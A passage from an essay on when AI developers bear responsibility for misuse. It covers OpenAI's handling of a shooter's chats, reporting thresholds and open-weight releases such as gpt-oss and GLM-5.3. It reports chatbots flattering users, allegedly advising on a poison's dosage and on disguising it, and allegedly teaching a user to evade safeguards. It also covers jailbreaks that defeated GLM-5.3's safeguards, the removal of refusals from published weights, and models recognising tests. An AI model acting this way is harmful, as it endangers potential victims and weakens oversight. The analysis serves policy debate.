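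Accounts differ on who decided against telling the police, and no court has settled the question. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees debated the matter and decided not to. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises the same report but says that management decided. In thirty complaints filed in September 2026, people who were at the school allege that OpenAI's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the police, and that the team in charge of public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that the head of that team took part in the decision.

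Even on OpenAI's own account, its rule can be criticized for covering only "imminent" violence. The attack came eight months after the review, so the rule would have excluded it even if the reviewers had known the date. The reviewers may have applied the rule correctly, in which case the fault lies with whoever wrote it.

The other criticism is that OpenAI could have rechecked the accounts it had already banned for violence in the months before the shooting. O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may not mention the target, means or timing of an attack, and that it would report the attacker's account under the new criteria. Her letter, sent sixteen days after the shooting, dated some of these changes to "several months ago", so the company had probably begun loosening its criteria before the attack. The criteria may have kept changing afterward,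 so a second look might still have missed this account. But a company that decides its old threshold was too high has a good reason to recheck the cases that fell just below it.

Nobody can know whether a report would have saved anyone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia sued the company in California in September, and its attorney general complained that OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's conversations (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI's policy is to give governments user data only through valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). This policy sensibly protects living users, but it also means that outsiders can't check whether the reviewers' judgement was reasonable.

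The victims' lawyers accuse OpenAI of two different wrongs: failing to report the attacker and aiding the attack. A company that reads a threat and keeps quiet has failed to prevent a harm, even if its model gave the attacker no help. It shares responsibility for the attack itself only if it contributed to it. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, describes a journalist's finding that the chatbot had taught the attacker how to get round its safeguards. That would be a contribution, though a much smaller one than supplying a weapon.

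### When the chatbot agrees too readily

In November 2026 a man in North Carolina sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder in 2025 and dropped the case the following April for lack of evidence, according to the Daily Pioneer article *US man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him*. No court has found that there was a plan. The husband alleges that the chatbot reinforced his wife's suspicions of him, then told her how much of a poisonous plant could kill and how someone might disguise it. She had said she was asking to protect herself because he might poison her. When she asked whether an autopsy would detect the poison, the chatbot allegedly replied that she was asking "for exactly the right reason".

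OpenAI responded that it had banned the user and given the police information for their investigation, but it didn't say when it banned her. If it did so before anyone complained, its monitoring worked to some extent, but if it did so after the police got in touch, the ban shows only that it can act once alerted.

Refusal may have been a more important safeguard than monitoring here. If the husband's account is accurate, the model should have refused to explain how to hide a poison, whatever reason the user gave. Someone who fears being poisoned needs to know the symptoms and whom to call, so this refusal would have withheld almost nothing an honest user needed. It also would not have required anyone to read her messages.

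Eight other lawsuits concern the chatbot's design. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks, including mass shootings (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). The states are seeking damages, penalties and court orders to change the product (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)). OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", such as parental controls, and that no system can be perfect.

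Much of this isn't misuse, since a troubled teenager whose self-harm a chatbot encourages isn't using it to wrong anyone. The allegation about planning attacks does involve misuse, and the allegation about agreeableness is relevant to it. Gardner's distinction between giving someone an opportunity and giving them a reason usually favours developers, who supply only opportunities. But a chatbot that tells an angry user he is right to be angry may also supply part of the reason.

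OpenAI is right that no system can be perfect, but that doesn't answer the charge that it misled people about risks it knew of. The states are suing under consumer protection laws, which concern what a company tells its customers, so they could win without a court deciding whether OpenAI shares the blame for a user's violence. Florida, which in June became the first state to sue, also accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. If proved, that would show OpenAI knew of a general danger, though not of any particular user.

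### With great responsibility comes great power

People who think OpenAI should have reported the Tumbler Ridge attacker are asking it to use its power over its customers. The American legal scholar Eugene Volokh reverses Spider-Man's motto and warns that great responsibility brings great power, because anyone who must answer for what people do will need to watch them, second-guess them and sometimes stop them.

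The line quoted earlier about common carriers and public morals comes from his oldest example. In the early 1900s, American officials demanded that telephone and telegraph companies cut off people suspected of illegal bookmaking, and some officials prosecuted the companies. Several courts refused to hold the companies responsible.

Telephone companies, unlike developers, could argue that the law gave them little choice of customers. But Volokh's other examples don't depend on this argument. In 1999 New York's highest court held that the email provider Prodigy wasn't liable for defamatory messages, although it was free to block them. The judges thought nobody wants an email company to supervise what its subscribers write.

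Landlords can also choose whom they deal with. In *Castaneda v. Olsher*, a man injured in a gang shootout at a mobile-home park argued that the owner shouldn't have rented to gang members. The California Supreme Court rejected the claim because such a duty would lead landlords to turn away anyone who might belong to a gang, judging by ethnicity, clothing or whether a family had teenage sons. A New York court likewise declined to hold a public housing authority liable for a mentally ill tenant's violence, fearing that the authority would start to investigate and evict everyone with a psychiatric history.

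Volokh explains that companies left to themselves mostly don't police customers because policing costs money, mistakes bring bad publicity, and competitors can advertise that they leave people alone. A norm of responsibility weakens all these restraints, because every competitor is under the same pressure and each can excuse its mistakes by saying that the public demanded vigilance. Companies then hire staff whose job is policing, and the staff find more to police. Volokh thinks this happened to social media companies in the 2010s.

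Technology makes the problem worse. American employers have long had to take reasonable care not to hire dangerous people, but courts didn't expect them to search criminal records nationwide until doing so became cheap. The legal standard never changed, yet employers now effectively have to run these checks for many jobs, and people with old convictions struggle to find work. Volokh expects AI to make it just as cheap to investigate customers.

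He claims that holding companies responsible for their customers has a downside that people should take into account, but he doesn't conclude that companies should never be responsible. Bars must refuse to serve drunk people, and gun dealers must run background checks, but legislatures wrote those duties narrowly and in advance.

Making AI companies answer for every user would seriously threaten privacy, because it gives them a reason to read everything people tell chatbots, including things they wouldn't say on the telephone. But a telephone company carries a conversation between two other people, while a chatbot's developer supplies one side of it. When the model refuses to write a threat, the developer isn't censoring anyone's correspondence, just as a speechwriter isn't when turning down a client.

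Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) see the opposite danger in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*. They quote Altman telling the US Senate that OpenAI wanted to give adults freedom and "to trust them to be responsible with the tool". They don't excuse people who misuse AI, but they think this attitude blames the user for a bad outcome and draws attention away from how the company designed the product.

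Volokh and his critics can both be right, because a developer can do a great deal without watching anyone. It can test the model before release, train it to refuse plainly dangerous requests and make it less prone to agree with users. These measures treat every user alike and give the company no information about any of them. Volokh's objection applies fully only to duties to single people out by monitoring, banning and, above all, reporting them.

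### The therapist's duty

Volokh himself mentions one profession that must report people. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's clinic that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned him and let him go, and nobody told Tarasoff or her parents. Two months later he killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, even if that means breaking the patient's confidentiality.

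Therapists depend on confidentiality more than telephone companies do, so the ruling is strong evidence that a promise of privacy can't excuse silence about a planned killing. The psychologist's duty came from what he knew and his relationship with the patient, even though he hadn't helped with the killing.

A dissenting judge raised an objection much like Volokh's. He argued that patients would stop confiding in therapists, that therapists predict violence badly, and that therapists afraid of being sued would have harmless patients locked up. The courts later narrowed the duty. In 1980 the same court found no duty to warn in the case of a boy in custody who had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood, without saying which, and killed one after his release.

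A developer differs from a therapist in ways that mostly weaken its duty to warn. The therapist has met the patient, can ask what he meant and has training in judging the answer. A reviewer at an AI company reads text from a stranger who may be writing a novel. The developer may also not know who the potential victims are, in which case it could warn only the police. Even when it can identify the person who seems to be at risk, warning them directly could be dangerous. For example, a woman might ask about poisons because she fears her husband will poison her, and a company that warned him could put her in greater danger.

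### Counting the alarms

The dissenting judge's worry about bad predictions becomes much more serious with a billion users. Take the model with 1.2 billion users, of whom 1,200 intend serious harm. An automated detector that caught 90 per cent of the dangerous users and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of the others would raise 1,080 true alarms and about 1.2 million false ones, so only about one alarm in 1,100 would be true.

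Human review can improve on this. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that automated systems flag conversations, trained staff read them in context, and a small share are investigated further. The company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Suppose each of the two human stages passes on 90 per cent of the dangerous users who reach it and 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

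| Stage | Dangerous users left | Harmless users left | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,200 | 1,199,998,800 | 1 in a million |
| After the detector | 1,080 | 1,200,000 | 0.09% |
| After the first review | 972 | 12,000 | 7.5% |
| After the deeper investigation | 875 | 120 | 88% |

The company can hardly call this impractical, because at ten minutes each, the first round of reviews takes 200,000 hours, or a year's work for about 125 people. The heavier burden falls on the 1.2 million harmless users whose conversations a stranger reads.

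The best stage to report users depends on how bad a wrongful report is. Suppose reporting a hundred dangerous users prevents one killing. Reporting users after the first review would then prevent nearly ten killings but send the police to 12,000 harmless people. Waiting for the deeper investigation would prevent about one fewer killing and spare 11,880 of those people a visit. Waiting is therefore better unless a killing is more than about 12,000 times as bad as a needless police visit. Reasonable people could disagree about whether it is, particularly since some visits end violently. But on any plausible view, reporting everyone the detector flags would be wrong.

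These figures overstate the reviewers' accuracy. The table assumes that each stage's errors are independent, but every stage reviews the same words, so a convincing crime novel could fool them all. Some threats are also easier to recognise than others, and a user who says nothing about a plan leaves nothing to detect.

### Reporting without reporting everyone

Even with these figures, 325 of the 1,200 dangerous users are never reported to the police. So a missed attacker does not by itself show that a company was careless. A better test is whether the company had a reasonable procedure and followed it. If courts blamed a company for every miss but never for a false report, it would protect itself by reporting far too many people, and the police would struggle to find the 875 dangerous users among them.

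The more severe the action a developer takes against a user, the stronger its evidence should be. A model can refuse a request on slight suspicion, because an honest person loses only one answer. A ban takes away a tool that someone may need for work, so it requires better evidence and a chance to appeal, and OpenAI says it offers appeals. A report to the police can bring armed officers to someone's door, so a developer should make one only when trained people have read the conversation and think serious violence is likely. A duty to report every crime would turn the developer into the censor Volokh fears, and in countries that jail people for dissent, it would require the developer to report dissidents.

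Banning a user who is planning violence is a poor substitute for reporting them. A ban stops the company's own model from helping, but it does little for potential victims if the user can open a second account or go to a competitor. It also leaves the company unable to see what the user does next, just when it has decided they are dangerous. When a company bans someone for planning violence, it should therefore consider reporting them to the authorities.

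Nobody who has to think about the company's reputation should decide whether to report a user. A report can embarrass the company by revealing that it reads users' conversations, and failing to report can embarrass it more. This conflict exists even if the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are wrong about what happened. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that the only people examining safety systems are "the same people who make money from it", and he criticises governments for letting companies decide what to report. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes (2026) urged the Canadian government two weeks after the shooting to bring chatbots under its planned law on online harms.

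A law could meet much of Volokh's objection if, like the rules for bars and gun dealers, it specified in advance what companies must do, in this case which threats to report, and didn't cover anything else users say. An outside auditor could then read samples of the cases a company reported and the cases it decided not to report. The auditor would need to see some private conversations, but far fewer than the company's reviewers already read.

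## When is a developer responsible for what is done with weights it published?

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor users, close accounts and report threats, but it can do none of this for copies that people have downloaded. Publishing the weights therefore either ends most of the developer's responsibility or shifts it to the decision to publish.

### What publication gives up

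In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this case with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published four months later. People were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, and if it had shown a similar flaw, OpenAI could not have taken those copies back.

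A developer can publish a corrected version, but people then have to install it. Honest users may be slow to do so, and a criminal who benefits from the flaw has good reason to keep the old copy.

The developer also loses monitoring, bans and filters. Safety training remains, but people who have the weights can remove it, and many do. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of published text models to stop them refusing, and that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Modifiers like the one in the running example are therefore common, and any developer should expect them.

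### Does responsibility end with control?

Nobody can blame the developer in the running example for failing to ban the fraudster, since it could no longer do so. But it may still be to blame for publishing the weights.

Suppose a man drinks all evening, drives home, and can't brake in time when a child runs into the road. Most people wouldn't excuse him, because he could have taken a taxi. Philosophers call this reasoning tracing. It holds a person responsible for something he couldn't control because it resulted from an earlier choice that he could control. A developer's loss of control over published weights likewise results from its decision to publish them.

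The comparison with drunk driving is unfair in that there is hardly ever a good reason to drive drunk, but there are often good reasons to publish a model. We can use tracing to identify which decision to judge, but not to determine whether that decision was wrong.

If publishing a model's weights ended the developer's responsibility for misuse, a developer could escape its duty to possible victims to watch for misuse by giving the model away, since it could then no longer monitor users. Companies would have the most reason to publish the models that most need monitoring.

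On the other hand, a company may give up control because it thinks nobody should have it. A developer that hosts a model can read its users' conversations, and a government can order it to hand them over or to cut people off. Zimmermann released PGP partly to protect people from that sort of power. So a developer that publishes weights is not necessarily shirking responsibility, but it does have to show that its reasons were good enough.

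A developer that hosts its model can make small corrections over years, but one that publishes the weights is responsible mainly for the decision to publish. It has to answer for what it could foresee at the time, including the likelihood that people would get better at altering the model and would combine it with new tools, but not for uses that nobody could have imagined.

A developer also has some duties after it publishes weights. It can warn the public about dangers it discovers, ask sites such as Hugging Face to remove altered copies, and hold back a stronger successor. These measures are much weaker than a ban, but a developer that learns of serious misuse and takes none of them has neglected something it could still do.

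### Four releases

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. It said that people might use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam, and at first published only a version less than a tenth the size of the largest. It published larger versions in May and August. Meanwhile, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how readers responded to the model's text and how well software could detect it. OpenAI published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

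Releasing GPT-2 in stages was a sound method, because at every stage OpenAI could still decide not to publish the next version. The model was weak by present standards, and some researchers thought the caution was a publicity stunt. OpenAI couldn't control what others published, though, and two researchers at Brown University published a replica of the full model in August 2019.

OpenAI published gpt-oss all at once in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers assumed that someone would try to use the model to cause harm, so they trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They compared these versions with other companies' published models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI judged to be below its own threshold for dangerous ability.

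*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Two Chinese models with published weights, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss-120b might add a little to what people could already do in biology with published models, and released it.

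OpenAI made a serious attempt to find out what a malicious user could get from the gpt-oss weights. But the comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it looks, because OpenAI could protect o3 with filters and account bans that gpt-oss would not have. An ability that is tolerable in a hosted model may be too dangerous in one that nobody can monitor. The comparison with other published models is more relevant, and there OpenAI couldn't rule out some added risk, so it had to justify its decision by the model's benefits.

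The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai wrote in the documentation that these abilities had developed faster than it expected (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, up from 24.4 per cent for the previous version. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations may use, scored 78.0 per cent, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters.

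Z.ai can't have been wholly surprised by its model's hacking ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) explains that the company had deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise. A company that trains a model for a skill may be surprised by how fast the skill grows, but it should have planned for the training to work.

During the two weeks, selected security firms tested the model under controlled conditions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed weights for safety reasons before. Z.ai also described several protections, including screening requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Of these, only the training stays with the weights when someone downloads them. Z.ai acknowledged that it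 couldn't control how people modified or used the model, and published the weights on 28 August.

A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so they had an interest in this result. But Irregular, a security research firm, also found the model dangerous. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, more than any other openly available model Irregular had tested.

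Z.ai's two-week delay was long enough to find out how capable the model was, but not to make its safeguards last. Testing before release counts as care only if some result would have stopped or changed the release. Z.ai announced the delay and its approximate length together, which suggests that it expected to publish the weights whatever its partners found.

Meta relied on a licence that forbade military use of its Llama models, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, mention allegations that people used the models for Chinese military purposes anyway. They conclude that who can obtain the weights matters more than what the licence permits.

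A licence has some effect on companies with a reputation and assets to lose, but little on an army beyond the reach of American courts or a fraudster who is already breaking the criminal law. By banning military use, Meta also showed that it had foreseen such use, so it can't cite the ban as proof that it did enough. Whether military use is morally wrong depends on the army and the war, but a clause against fraud has the same enforcement problem.

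| Release | Misuse the developer foresaw | What it tested | What it could still control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Readers' responses and detection, between stages | The larger versions, until November |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Biological and computer attacks with altered versions | Versions it had altered for harm | Nothing in the copies |
| GLM-5.3, 2026 | Hacking | Hacking ability, with vetted partners for two weeks | Its hosted version |
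| Llama | Military and other forbidden uses | By July 2025, no published assessment of its newest models against its own safety framework | Legal action over the licence |

All three developers foresaw misuse, so none can claim ignorance, but they differ in how much they learned before the decision became final. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss came closest to showing what capabilities a criminal would have, while its release of GPT-2 gave it the most opportunity to change its plans.

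### The case for publishing

Zhang reports that Kapoor and colleagues name five properties that set published weights apart. More people can use them, and users can customise them more thoroughly and adapt and run them on their own machines. The developer can't withdraw the model, and it can't monitor or moderate its use.

Many honest users count the last two properties as benefits. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model doesn't have to send patients' records to anyone. A company that builds a product on published weights knows that the developer can't change the model or switch it off. This lack of control also means that a dangerous model can't be recalled.

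Some research also requires the weights. Scientists studying how a model reaches its answers have to examine its internal workings, which a hosted service doesn't normally allow. Outsiders with a copy can check a company's safety claims by attacking the model as a criminal would. Such research protects people from both misuse and the model's own faults.

Published models have already been used for defense. Z.ai says its models have found over 2,400 security flaws, more than 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. In July 2026 Hugging Face said it had used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models, because safeguards had stopped leading American models from helping. Refusals that block attackers can also block people responding to an attack, particularly when both ask similar questions.

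The most ambitious argument for publishing weights is that if only a few companies hold the strongest models, they decide who may use them, for what and at what price. Howard objects to safety duties on general tools partly for this reason. Z.ai argued similarly that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and the volunteers who maintain free software, not just to the partners of a few closed developers. Z.ai has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with those developers, but a volunteer who maintains widely used software may need such a tool as much as a bank does.

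### The case for holding back

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accept that openness has served software well but argue that the most capable models will be different. Volunteers can usually fix a flaw in an open program, and most users want to install the fix. Finding out why a model gives dangerous help takes much longer, the fix may not work, and the people who want the dangerous help won't install it.

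They are most concerned with extreme harm, such as biological weapons or attacks on essential services. In 2023 they thought models were arguably not yet capable of causing it. They recommended that developers not publish some future models "at least initially", and expected that such models might become safe to publish later, as society got better at withstanding misuse.

Seger and colleagues also argue that developers can achieve many of the goals of openness in other ways, such as giving researchers special access to a model, letting auditors examine it, or giving the public a say in its development. These alternatives suit research and auditing best. They do much less for a firm that wants independence from the developer, because the developer grants the access and can end it. The argument from power therefore still holds despite their proposal, though it has to outweigh the danger of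 the particular model.

For hacking, that danger has grown quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by having them attack simulated networks. One exercise is a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, kept pace with a leading closed model from that February as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the leading published models four to seven months behind the closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Safeguards did little to hinder the testers. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how a model would perform against a well-protected company.

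The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar estimate. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model's overall ability with that of a closed model released six months earlier, and its hacking ability with that of one released four months earlier. CAISI later found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, was better at hacking than GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 then overtook both, and in September CAISI judged it the strongest published model for hacking.

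Withholding a model may do a lot of good even if everybody knows that a competitor will soon publish an equivalent one, provided that defenders use the delay to prepare. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated attacks by itself, to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Within five months, anyone could download a model with similar abilities.

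### The House chairmen's report

American politicians have also begun to worry about published weights, but mostly for other reasons. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two committees of the House of Representatives published an investigation of Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). In the foreword, they compare the models with equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE, which small American telephone companies bought because it was cheap and worked. They warn that removing a foreign technology later takes years and costs billions of dollars.

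Companies adopt Chinese models, according to the chairmen, because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses them for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash uses 25 families of Chinese models and thinks it would need six months to replace one that it has built into a larger system. Neither company has a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer or has paid one.

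The investigation is mainly about dependence on a rival state, which isn't misuse in the sense that matters here, and a Chinese developer owes fraud victims exactly what an American one does. But the findings are relevant to responsibility. They are strong evidence that published weights are useful, since large companies chose them over models with more support. They also show how little a developer can do after publication, even for users who would gladly cooperate. The developer has no contract with these users, may not know who they are, and would have to wait months for them to replace a faulty model.

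One of the report's recommendations is "Know What Is Running". A company that builds a product on weights nobody can recall takes on some of the duties the developer has given up, such as keeping track of which version it uses and installing repairs. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, mentions that companies used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. An honest company can reasonably be expected to track versions and install repairs, but this duty does nothing about the modifier or the fraudster, who have no wish to be careful.

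### What due care might mean

Özcan and colleagues found no generally accepted standard for when a developer may publish an advanced model. One company can publish a model after hardly any tests, even if another company would think it too dangerous to publish. Several later proposals largely agree on what precautions to take. The most detailed is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the model developer Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI and published in November 2026, after the release of GLM-5.3. Its main precautions apply only to models close to the strongest available, and it recommends much lighter measures for weaker ones. A student who publishes a small model would have little to do, which partly answers the worry that safety duties would overburden small developers.

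**Testing altered versions.** A developer that tests only the version it plans to publish learns how the model behaves when nobody alters it. Z.ai and Concordia AI recommend testing what a skilled, well-funded person could turn the model into, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They distinguish ordinary users, skilled individuals, professional teams, and groups with resources like a developer's own. One group can help the others, as when a professional team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result.

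Testers therefore have to say whom they are imitating. Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six features:

- technical skill
- knowledge of the subject
- organisation
- equipment and infrastructure
- money
- time

If a developer's staff fail to get dangerous help from an altered model after a week of trying, that is some evidence that amateurs would fail in the same time, but much weaker evidence that a criminal group would fail given a year.

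Tests can also miss things. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often recognise when someone is testing them, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed. A clean result justifies some confidence, but a developer planning an irreversible release should rely on it less than one that can correct mistakes.

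Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data is one of the few safeguards that publishing the weights doesn't undo, because a model can't easily recover knowledge it never had. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which this greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology. One method took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

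The evidence on filtering is mixed, however. OpenAI's researchers found that the filtering they tried on gpt-oss made no useful difference. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole technical field, and poorly when they try to change a general tendency, such as a willingness to be rude. It is also unclear whether filtering could separate attack from defence in computer security, since both need the same knowledge. Filtering also doesn't stop someone who already has a dangerous document from giving it to the model.

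A developer can release a model in stages, first offering hosted access, then controlled downloads for approved users, and finally the weights. At each stage, it learns something about how people use the model while it can still stop the release. Z.ai and Concordia AI cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. But a stage protects the public only if it lasts long enough for the developer to learn something and for others to prepare. The newsletter *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

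**Thresholds for withholding.** Z.ai and Concordia AI sort models into three zones. In the green zone, a developer may publish the weights because the risk would be acceptable even if people modified the model to cause harm. In the yellow zone, it should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. They recommend setting these thresholds lower for published models than for hosted ones. They also recommend considering how well society could cope, so a model that is too dangerous to publish one year might be safe to publish the next.

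This scheme is sensible, but it leaves the hardest judgement to the developer. Z.ai, for example, wrote of GLM-5.3 that once weights are public, safety training is the only safeguard that still applies, and that the remaining risk depends largely on whether that training lasts. If Fasano and colleagues are right that simple tricks usually defeated the training, the model seems to belong in the yellow zone at best, yet Z.ai published the weights two weeks after announcing the model. Z.ai could reply that defenders gained more than attackers, but it would then have to support that comparison with evidence, not just describe the benefits.

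A threshold for what counts as too dangerous works best if the developer sets it before training. A developer that already has test results, a finished model and a launch date will be tempted to set the threshold just above those results. The developer should also account for the gradual rise in risk from one release to the next, and weigh expected benefits against expected harms as Douglas describes.

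Filtering and catastrophe thresholds do not do much to prevent ordinary fraud, because a fraudster needs little more than a model that can write letters. For this kind of misuse, due care consists mainly of testing what the model can do once altered, releasing it in stages, and giving the people who can stop fraud time to prepare.

### Two developers and one fraud

Suppose two developers train equally capable general-purpose models, teach them to refuse requests for help with fraud, and plan to publish the weights. The figures that follow are invented.

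The careful developer decides before training that it won't publish the weights as long as an altered version could deceive more than one person in ten. It removes the refusals from a private copy and has the copy send simulated scams to 800 volunteers, who have agreed to receive one at some point. One in eight of them, 100 people, would have paid. The developer therefore offers only hosted access for six months. It bans accounts that send scams, studies how they work, and shows banks and telephone companies what to look for. The banks begin to delay first payments to unfamiliar accounts. In a second test that includes these delays, only one volunteer in sixteen would have paid. The benefits to honest users seem large, and hosted access isn't enough for some of them, so the developer publishes the weights.

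The modifier removes the refusals anyway, and the fraudster writes to 8,000 strangers. One in sixteen pays $500, so 500 victims lose $250,000 in total.

The careless developer never tests an altered version. It attaches a licence that forbids fraud and publishes the weights on the planned launch date. Its modifier and fraudster do exactly the same things, but the banks have had no warning, so one stranger in eight pays. The 1,000 victims lose $500,000 in total.

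Both developers contributed to a fraud by supplying the weights that the fraudster used, and both could foresee that someone would use their models this way. The careful developer has a justification, because it found out how dangerous its model was, waited when it proved too dangerous, reduced the danger, and published for benefits it couldn't provide more safely. It should still regret the 500 victims' losses and help to catch the fraudster. A victim may well think that its threshold of one in ten was too lenient, but the developer doesn't deserve blame unless someone can show that the threshold was unreasonable.

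The careless developer is to blame, even though it did not want fraud and trained its model to refuse, because it could have found the problem in-house and could have delayed publication. It might reply that a careful developer would have published eventually and 500 people would still have been cheated, so it should be held responsible only for the other 500.

That reply works better as an argument about money than about blame. Care would have halved the number of victims, but nobody can tell which people would have been spared. The developer could fairly offer each of the 1,000 victims half of their loss, or $250,000 in all, while the fraudster remains liable for the full amount. But when the careless developer published, it didn't know whether an altered copy would deceive one person in eight, one in two or nobody. It took that risk with everyone who might receive a message, and it would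 be equally to blame for doing so if no fraudster had ever downloaded the model.

The care required of a developer depends on what the model can do. If the test showed that an altered copy could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, better bank security would not help, and one success could kill more people than all the frauds combined. A careful developer would try retraining the model without the dangerous material and withhold the weights if that failed, while a careless one would publish them without knowing the danger.

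The careful developer's tests might still miss the dangerous ability, and its published model might contribute to a disaster far worse than anything the careless developer caused. It would then bear less blame for much more harm, because blame depends on what it could have known and done. Victims will find that hard to accept, particularly if only the developer has seen the tests. Özcan and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. A careful developer should therefore publish its threshold before training and its test results before release, or show them to an independent assessor if the details would help criminals, so that people harmed by its model can tell it apart from a careless one.
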